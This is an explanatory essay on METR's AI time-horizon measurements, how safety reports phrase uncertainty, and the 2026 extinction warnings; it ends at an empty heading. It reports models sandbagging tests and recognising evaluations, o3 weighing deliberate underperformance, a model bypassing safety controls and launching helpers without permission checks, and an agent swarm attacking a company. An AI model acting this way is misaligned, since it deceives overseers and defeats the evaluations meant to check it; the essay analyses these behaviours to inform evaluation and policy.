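Each AI model attempts every task several times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon.

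For Claude Opus 4.6, h was 11 hours 59 minutes. The same curve gave an 80% success rate for tasks of about 70 minutes, so β was about 0.6. With these values, the curve slopes very gently around the headline figure of 12 hours. The model has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping, which shows how much a result depends on the particular sample. A computer draws a new set of task groups at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It redraws the tasks within each group and the attempts at each task in the same way, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, each error bar covers the middle 95% of the results.

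METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The trend line for 2019 to 2025 has a doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but recent models have improved faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects these two figures, which were 165 and 109 days on METR's original set of 170 tasks.

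In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The November tests also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

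### One error bar, in months

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower end, or about 3.5 doublings.

At the long-run rate METR was reporting then, 3.5 doublings take 3.5 × 196 = 686 days, or nearly two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, they take just over a year. If someone had asked in December 2025 how long AI would take to reach a 20-hour horizon, the long-run trend would have given a best estimate of about 13 months. But 20 hours was just inside the interval, so AI might already have reached it.

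The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, was even wider. Cotra gave it as 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. None of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours, so the upper end comes entirely from extending the curve far beyond any task the model attempted.

METR can narrow an interval by adding long tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings instead of 3.5. But by May, with an even stronger model on the chart, METR had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200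 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

### How people misread the chart

In February 2026 an article in MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The journalist Derek Thompson recounts that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it in various ways. A month earlier, one of the method's main authors had published a note at METR correcting several of these misreadings.

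The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a human. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Many people misread the time horizon as how long an AI can work unattended, much as they take the growing width of the hurricane cone for a growing storm. The mistake is easy to make because METR's chart has hours on its vertical axis and AI models as its dots. METR's own 2025 summary used the phrase "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", which does little to prevent this.

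People also treat the estimate as precise. According to the note, Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been 3.5 hours or 6.5, and it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR still published the estimate to the minute, though "about five hours" would have been just as useful.

A third misreading is that the result applies to every kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day, let alone do every job.

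Even the doubling time is easy to misstate. It refers to the length of the tasks, but Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does. A benchmark may show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

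The 50% is ambiguous too. It could mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the other half. In practice, it means something in between. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an even chance. Much of a user's uncertainty is about which kind of task they have, which the chart doesn't show.

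The curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, because it compares different tasks. Some analysts noticed that success falls off more slowly with task length than it would if the risk per hour were constant, and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been working. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this doesn't follow, because the curve would have the same shape if every task had its own constant risk, high for some and low for others. So a manager can't use METR's curve to justify no longer checking on an agent that has already worked for hours without trouble.

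### Errors outside the error bar

METR's error bars show sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a model on one particular collection of tasks. They don't account for possible errors in the human times, or for doubts about validity, which is whether the test measures what people take it to measure.

In *Against the METR graph*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Witkin first criticizes METR's measurements of how long humans take to complete its tasks. METR's original data had only about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited many of the people through its employees' professional networks and paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. When METR tried issues from its own codebase, its engineers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired. Witkin concludes that the human times, and therefore the horizons,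 are too long, and that the graph "cannot be saved".

METR did not comment before the article appeared, but it accepts part of the criticism. It says on its chart page that the human times are probably too long, because contractors know less about a project than the people who normally work on it. METR argues that the trend matters more than any single value. If every human time were five times too long, every dot would be five times too high, but the line would be just as steep.

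Witkin replies that the errors need not be equal. Suppose the times for hour-long tasks are correct, but 16-hour tasks would take a real specialist only eight hours. Then a measured rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, would really be a rise from one hour to eight, which is three. If the rise took 16 months, the doubling time would be more than five months instead of four. METR can't rule this out, because in January 2026 it had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In its January note, METR acknowledges that a systematic error in these estimates could make it misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

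An independent reanalysis supports METR's trend but also some of Witkin's doubts about the individual values. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The intervals around individual models widened by 14%, far less than Witkin had suggested. But if the people METR timed were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals, by as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look too short and progress would look too slow, the opposite of Witkin's concern.

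METR has also examined its own statistical choices. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when the analysis included only tasks that METR had never made public, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Also adjusting for errors in the human times lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the bottom of the 95% interval. METR's researcher warned against relying on the adjusted figure, which is very uncertain. Other choices raise the estimates. In the LessWrong reanalysis, accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

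METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians from the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on the chart.

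Their method was also better than a refined version of METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures they used. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their estimates lay outside METR's 95% intervals. Redrawing the sample can't reveal a mistake like this, because every redraw uses the same assumption about the curve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks could contain another unusually flat or steep stretch, so METR should check its new tasks for one.

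Even if the statistics are good, METR's time horizons may not reflect how well AI does real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on other people and on unstated goals. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

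A factor of 33 is five doublings, more than the whole width of the first Opus 4.5 interval. The comparison is rough, since Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index of AI ability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But other evidence points the same way. METR's own follow-up work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

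The steep rise on METR's tasks is real, and November's results show that it has continued. It is far less certain how much of the rise carries over to other work. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the error bars but would not resolve that uncertainty.

### The error bar and the cone

The hurricane cone and METR's error bar both show the uncertainty around a best estimate, but they differ in almost every other way.

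| | Hurricane cone | METR's error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Where a storm's centre will go | What an existing model can do |
| Source of the width | Forecast errors of the past five years | Redrawn samples of tasks and attempts |
| Coverage | About two-thirds | 95% |
| Varies from case to case | No, every storm in an ocean gets the same circles | Yes, it widens as models outgrow the tasks |
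| Later check | The storm's actual track | None |
| Left out | Wind, rain, surge and the storm's size | Errors in human times, the shape of the curve, other kinds of work |
| Common misreading | The area in danger | Hours of unattended work |

The most important difference is that forecasters can later check a hurricane forecast against what happened, whereas nobody can observe a model's true time horizon. The National Hurricane Center's past errors therefore reflect every cause of error, including those nobody had thought of. METR's interval includes only the errors that its resampling can imitate, and it may be too wide or too narrow without anyone noticing.

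As a partial substitute, METR can measure the same model again with different tasks. It lists seven models with estimates from both its original task set and the January 2026 set. Six of the new estimates fell inside the old 95% intervals, and one, for a version of GPT-4, fell just below its old interval. This result is reassuring, but the test was not demanding, since about two-thirds of the tasks in the new set came from the old one.

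An interval like the cone's would also have to describe the future. METR's trend lines can be used as forecasts and roughly tested. METR remeasured Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and estimated a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending that figure by a year, to November 2026, gives very different results depending on which of METR's doubling times is used.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
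|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR's figure had reached 27 hours by November. The forecast from the longest trend was half a doubling too low, and the one from the shortest trend was almost two doublings too high. Cotra's January median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year now looks close to right.

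This is a single case, and even here the score is doubtful because METR changed the tasks. To build an interval from its past errors, METR would have to publish dated forecasts for fixed periods ahead and say in advance which trend it was using. It would also need to keep measuring on a common set of tasks, or at least test some models on both the old set and the new one. Its measurements would have to be much more precise than its forecasts. The Center knows a storm's actual track to within a few miles, but if a measurement is uncertain by two or three doublings, a forecast that appears to be off by one may have been right.

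Above all, METR would need many cases, and these accumulate slowly. The chart dates from March 2025, so no one could check a year-ahead forecast based on it before March 2026. Forecasts made a month apart also cover almost the same stretch of progress, so they tend to be wrong together, whereas the Center gets new storms every season. For several years, an interval based on METR's past errors would have to be very wide, and it would still cover only performance on METR's kind of task, just as the cone covers only the storm's centre.

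### What could improve the chart

Experiments on hurricane maps provide some guidance, though no one has tested their findings on AI charts. The best-supported change is to replace a bounded region with separate examples. METR's bootstrapping already produces thousands of possible horizons for each model, and a designer could draw 20 of them as faint dots in place of the bar. People who saw such examples on hurricane maps judged risk as changing gradually instead of treating the edge as a limit. On METR's chart, this might stop readers from taking 20 hours 25 minutes as the longest horizon Opus 4.5 could have. It might also turn a chart of some 30 models into a cloud of dots, and some readers would pick out the highest dot and quote it.

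The hurricane studies give less reason to blur the ends of the bars, since soft edges didn't bring students' forecasts closer to the experts'. They also suggest that explanations alone will not be enough, because students who read that the cone contained 67% of the paths still treated its edge as a boundary. METR's chart page clearly addresses most of the common misreadings, but it does so in a list of questions below the chart, which someone who sees only a screenshot on social media won't see. The screenshot does include the axis label. A label such as "Time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the AI completes half the time" is clumsy, but it would correct two misreadings.

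The same reasoning applies to the headline number. In the experiment on intelligence reports, people understood probability terms best when the range was printed beside the word. METR could follow that example by writing "about 5 hours (2 to 20)" wherever the estimate appears. It could also show the 80% horizon next to the 50% one. Readers who saw "12 hours at 50%, 70 minutes at 80%" would find it hard to think that a model can safely take over any task shorter than 12 hours.

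The National Hurricane Center hid its black line because people relied on it too much, but that lesson doesn't apply to METR's trend line. The line is the most reliable part of METR's chart and the individual dots are the least reliable, so it would make more sense to fade the dots.

METR needs a logarithmic axis to fit seconds and hours on the same chart, but the axis makes large errors look small. The upper arm of the first Opus 4.5 error bar is about one and a half times as long as the lower arm, but on an ordinary axis it would be five times as long. Hurricane maps have no logarithmic axis, so they offer no guidance on this problem.

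Researchers could test all this cheaply by adapting the Miami team's survey of Floridians. They would show each person a randomly chosen version of the chart and ask whether statements such as "This model can work alone for five hours" or "This model could do half of an accountant's tasks" are true or false. The survey should include the general public and also journalists and legislative staff, who pass the chart on to others.

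## How AI safety reports word their uncertainty

Policymakers often read results like METR's in a longer report rather than on METR's own page. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) projects the time-horizon trend forward, at an 80% success rate. According to its summary box, if progress continues at its current rate, AI systems "will be able to" complete software tasks by 2030 that take engineers several days. A few pages later, on the same condition, AI systems "could" do so. "Could" is a much weaker claim than "will", and the writers don't explain the change.

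The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it makes no policy recommendations. Policymakers also read system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new AI models, in which each company judges its own product.

### A report without a scale

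IPCC authors have fixed lists of terms for likelihood and confidence, but Bengio and colleagues give their readers no such lists. Their glossary defines more than 100 terms, including risk, which it describes as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. It has no entry for "likely", "plausible" or "confidence", and the introduction doesn't supply a scale either. Readers must decide for themselves whether "deeply uncertain" expresses more uncertainty than "highly uncertain", and how "substantial uncertainty" and "unusually ambiguous" compare with them.

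The report indicates the quality of its evidence in other ways. Sections on individual risks have a passage headed "Evidence gaps". The one on biological and chemical weapons points out that most tests examine a single AI tool, while a real attacker might combine several, so nobody knows whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. In the reference list, an asterisk marks work that AI companies published or that mostly their own staff wrote. The asterisks show that the report's statements about companies' safeguards rest largely on the companies' own documents.

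AI safety reports usually describe disagreement by contrasting "some experts" with "others". For example, some find it plausible that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues trace this dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This breakdown is helpful because researchers can study each question separately. But readers can't tell from "some" and "others" whether experts are split evenly or 95 to five.

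### Twenty-two uncertain sentences

Sections of the report open with a box of key information, and many busy readers probably read only that. The boxes on capabilities by 2030, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control together contain 22 sentences that express uncertainty.

| What the sentence expresses | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 7 | "Loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems are 'misaligned'" |
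| Confidence (evidence or agreement) | 7 | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" |
| Mere possibility | 8 | "a misaligned system might provide false information" |

Sorting the 22 takes judgement, and another reader might sort two or three differently. More importantly, none of the 22 gives a probability, however they are sorted. A few contain numbers, such as a possible 125-fold growth in the computing power used to train the largest models, but these are amounts, not probabilities.

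The sentences that say only that something could happen are the least useful for decisions. "Could" is true of anything that isn't impossible, so hearing that two harms could happen doesn't help a legislator who can fund preparation for only one of them. Not all of these sentences need a probability, though. The one about a misaligned system (an AI whose goals conflict with what people intended) mainly explains how such a system might behave.

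Some boxes leave out a probability that appears in the main text. The box on capabilities states that AI systems "could accelerate progress" by contributing to AI research. The main text describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting all kinds of events. A minister would learn much more if the box gave these two medians instead of only the word "could".

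### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for having to make decisions about a new technology before there is strong evidence about its benefits or risks. A government that acts early may pass useless or harmful rules. If it waits for proof, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The first mistake resembles a false alarm and the second a miss. Unlike a forecaster watching a storm, a legislature can put off its decision for a year or two. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive, and some of it won't arrive by itself. AI companies know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. A disclosure law might make more of it public. Studying whether AI helps people make biological weapons could break security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers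 often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

### "We could not rule it out"

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, requires these protections for models that could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* stated that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but it used them anyway. According to the full report on the decision, Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", its name for the stricter protections.

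Other companies reasoned similarly that year. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI applied extra safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after one of its early-warning alerts.

In an AI safety report, "cannot rule out" means that the chance a model has a dangerous ability is too high to ignore. The phrase doesn't specify how high, so it fits a 5% chance as well as a 95% chance. Similarly, a doctor who can't rule out a broken wrist will put it in a splint, but the patient shouldn't conclude that it is probably broken.

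Whether a company can rule out a danger also depends on how good its tests are. A company that had run no tests could truthfully say it couldn't rule one out, and so could a company whose thorough tests had found worrying results. Because the statement is consistent with every outcome, nobody can score it for calibration.

The formula works well for decisions about safeguards, though, as the cost-loss rule shows. Suppose stricter safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent an attack causing $100 billion of damage. They are worth having if the chance of the attack is above 0.1%. If an unprotected model with the dangerous ability has a one-in-50 chance of leading to such an attack, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 5%, because 5% ÷ 50 is 0.1%. The company therefore only needs to know whether that chance is below 5% after testing,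 since it would make the same decision at 10% as at 90%.

Anthropic's policy applies stricter protections to a model that reaches the capability threshold, and also to one that the company hasn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. The company therefore bears the burden of showing that a model is safe, as it should when missing a dangerous model is so much worse than raising a false alarm.

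Other decisions require more information. A government choosing between checks on orders for synthetic DNA and better hospital preparations needs to know whether the probability of danger is closer to 5% or 95%. It also needs to know how likely an attack is to follow, which depends on whether anyone wants to make a weapon, can get the materials and can do the laboratory work.

### Alarm or reassurance

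A company's statement that it "can't rule out" a danger can frighten one reader and calm another. Companies rarely say this about faults in their products, so one reader may assume that the company has found something. The phrase also draws attention to reasons why the danger might be real, as "a small possibility" does and "unlikely" does not. Another reader, noticing that the company found no proof, acted out of caution and has already added safeguards, may conclude that the matter is closed.

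Jared Kaplan of Anthropic tried to prevent both readings in an interview for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said he was not claiming that the model was definitely risky, but added that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". "Close enough" suggests a probability well above the minimum, which "can't rule it out" doesn't convey by itself.

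The wording can also make it harder to hold a company to its promises. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter was confused about the difference between a model that has reached the ASL-3 threshold and a model that Anthropic treats as if it had. The commenter asked whether the company had technically broken its original commitment if Opus 4 hadn't definitely reached the threshold. The difference matters a great deal for accountability, even though it hardly matters for safety, since the protections are the same.

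### The same question in September 2026

More than a year later, Anthropic was still unsure about the same point. Its *System Card* (2026) of September 1 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stronger and weaker safeguards. The model would meet one threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.

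The card contains three statements about whether the model passes the CB-1 threshold, each with a different degree of certainty. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the chapter on catastrophic risks, the company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, so it treats this one as if it did. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. A policymaker who reads only the summary will take away a stronger claim than the chapter supports.

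The test results explain some of the hesitation. The model scored 0.58 on virology questions on which experts averaged 0.22, and it passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two long planning tasks. In a test of whether it could design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this last test is very informative about real-world success and plans to drop it.

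The burden of proof is different for a second threshold, CB-2, which concerns whether the model could replace the very rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic "determined", with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of this threshold, but restricted its help with sensitive biology anyway. No expert who tested the model rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist. But the company also had five teams of biologists and AI experts plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That evidence would be hard to dismiss under a rule of "safe only if ruled out". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, highlighted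 how much the decision depends on such human-run evaluations.

Anthropic now relies less on thresholds that a model either passes or doesn't. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a February 2026 policy change that shifted the emphasis to assessments of overall risk. These assessments are also stated in words. The September card calls the chemical and biological risk that remains at the CB-1 level with safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

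In its September card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the AI's own misaligned behaviour, from "very low" in the card for the earlier Mythos 5 to "low". The reason was that incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. Lower confidence can justify a higher estimate. If a company was sure that a risk was 0.1%, and new information makes 1.9% equally plausible, its best single estimate rises to 1%. But a reader who sees only the two labels can't tell whether the company found evidence of danger or realised that it knew less than it had thought, or whether its estimate doubled or increased tenfold.

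The same card gives numbers where frequency data exist. Anthropic's monitors caught the model bypassing safety controls or launching helpers with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they examined.

### When the model recognises the test

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues quote working notes from OpenAI's o3 that discuss whether its task was a test and whether to do badly on purpose in order to be released. In other experiments, models showed what evaluators call sandbagging, scoring lower than usual on tests of their abilities after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions.

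Sandbagging weakens evidence that a model is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous. A model that does something dangerous in a test has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that doesn't may either lack the ability or be hiding it. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a test catches 18 of them with no false positives. Of the 82 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2%. Now suppose that half of the 20 recognise the test and hide what they can do. If the test catches nine of the other ten, 91 models pass and 11 of them are dangerous, or about 12%. A company whose model passes would see the same result in both cases, but should be far less reassured in the second.

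The International Report mentions the problem prominently, but the wording of its conclusions doesn't always reflect it. In its executive summary, the report states flatly that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control, then warns in the next sentence that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models can recognise tests. If tests can miss these capabilities, the first statement is too strong, and "tests have not found the capabilities" would be more accurate.

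Company system cards vary in how they report uncertainty. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company added that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic doesn't discuss whether the model recognises tests. It does write that the model may be harder to monitor than others, and it carefully says that monitoring "did not find" any sandbagging. A section on how reliable the alignment assessment is starts on page 127, so few legislators are likely to read it.

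### Two sentences rewritten

Safety reports could give a number, a range and a judgement of the evidence in the same space that they now use for "could". The International Report's statement that AI systems "could accelerate progress" by contributing to AI research might become:

> There is about a 14% chance (8–20%) that, within the next few years, AI will make six years' worth of progress in two years. The evidence is weak because these figures are the median answers of two groups of forecasters in a pilot study, and there is no past case to check them against.

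The 14% is the midpoint between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. The range shows only how far those medians differ, so the full uncertainty is wider. The sentence would also need a date, because forecasters who know of the 1.7-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project reported in November 2026 might well give higher figures. The original "could" needs no date because it would have been just as true at 1% or 90%.

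The second example is from the September system card: "It is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold." The figures below for this example are invented, because only Anthropic could supply real ones.

> We think there is a 70% chance (40–90%) that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. Our knowledge is moderate. The model beat the experts' average on virology questions and met our threshold on two planning tasks, but these tests measure answers and plans, not laboratory work.

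From this version, a regulator would learn that the company thinks the model probably has the ability, which "difficult to say" conceals. The regulator would also learn that watching people do harmless laboratory work with the model's help would be a good way to narrow the range.

### The case against numbers

Many researchers would object to both rewrites. Nobody has recorded how often AI models have helped novices build weapons, so a figure of 70% would be somebody's opinion but would look like a measurement. The experiments with IPCC sentences showed that readers believe a narrow range even when nothing supports it. A company also has an interest in the answer, and may choose a convenient probability if nobody can prove it wrong.

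Some forecasters refuse on principle to give probabilities. The International Report includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, explains that the OECD presents them as plausible futures without probabilities because current evidence can't rule out any of them. Xavier argues that governments should choose rules that would work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. That is sensible where such rules exist, but a government with a limited budget can't prepare equally for every scenario. If it spends more on one than another, it has made a judgement about how likely they are or how much harm they would do.

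Climate reports offer a more practical warning for AI safety reports. O'Reilly argues in *Uncertainty* that the IPCC's fixed terms push aside knowledge that is hard to quantify, including Indigenous knowledge and much social science. Reports can also omit important dangers. The IPCC's 2007 report left the rapid flow of polar ice out of its assessment, although it noted the omission, and someone building a sea wall needs to know about such extremes.

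Governments can also use the official uncertainty terms to obstruct a report's approval. They approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, and at the 2021 meeting Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly objected to statements that lacked these terms. For example, they opposed "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" wasn't an approved term. O'Reilly describes this as a way to slow the proceedings and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. The International AI Safety Report is less exposed to this tactic because its writers have full discretion over the text and governments' nominees only advise.

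### Judging the strength of knowledge

Risk science, a field that grew out of debates over nuclear power and other hazards, offers a way to address the objection about missing records. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain that frequencies alone can't express uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Risk scientists often use subjective probabilities instead. These express how likely an assessor thinks an event is, given the evidence, as a single figure or a range. "Between 25% and 50%", for instance, means that the assessor considers the event at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one.

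The assessor then judges the knowledge behind the probability as strong, moderate or weak, and describes the data, methods and main assumptions. A careful team with little data should call its knowledge weak, but its assessment may still be better than one with plenty of data and hidden assumptions. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that probabilities are more informative and trustworthy with such a judgement attached, but say the best way to communicate risk remains an open question.

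This advice conflicts with the IPCC's rule that authors normally need high confidence before they state a likelihood. Risk scientists would give the probability anyway and label the knowledge behind it as weak. The choice matters for AI because under the IPCC's rule the most serious risks would almost never get a number. With the risk scientists' approach, though, a journalist can quote "70%" and leave out the label "moderate". Putting the label in the same sentence as the number would make that harder.

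AI researchers sometimes leave out uncertainty even when they have plenty of cases to study. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair, where researchers can test thousands of applications. Only one of 21 common fairness measures could express a probability, and three-quarters of the time, researchers didn't estimate how much their results might vary. The team proposes a standard report card for AI risks but hasn't yet tested whether it helps readers.

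A judgement of knowledge helps readers decide how far to trust a probability, but it doesn't show whether the assessor estimates probabilities well. To show that, companies would need to make some forecasts that can be checked against events. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it promised to keep testing the model and said it might remove the stricter protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It could have published its probability that the model would turn out to be below the threshold. With a few dozen such forecasts about its own tests, readers could begin to check whether results it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

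## The extinction warnings of autumn 2026 and the charge of crying wolf

In a September 2026 post on X, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Far more people learned about AI risk from the post than from system cards, which few members of the public read. Within weeks, critics were accusing the AI industry of crying wolf.

### From a resignation to the White House

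On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was also leaving the industry.

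Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI behave in line with human goals), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Maxwell explains that the fear was about future systems that might improve themselves.

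The heads of the companies followed. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down. Altman acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", as ABC30's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported. But in a longer post on September 14, he said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay fast, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026).

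President Donald Trump answered the same day with six posts. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the AI warnings to those about climate change, which he has also called a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump's position then softened. On September 29 he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November he told 60 Minutes that the dangers were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what measures he had in mind. The warnings may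 have helped change his tone, but AI data centres had also become a major issue in the approaching mid-term elections.

### What happened to the 10%

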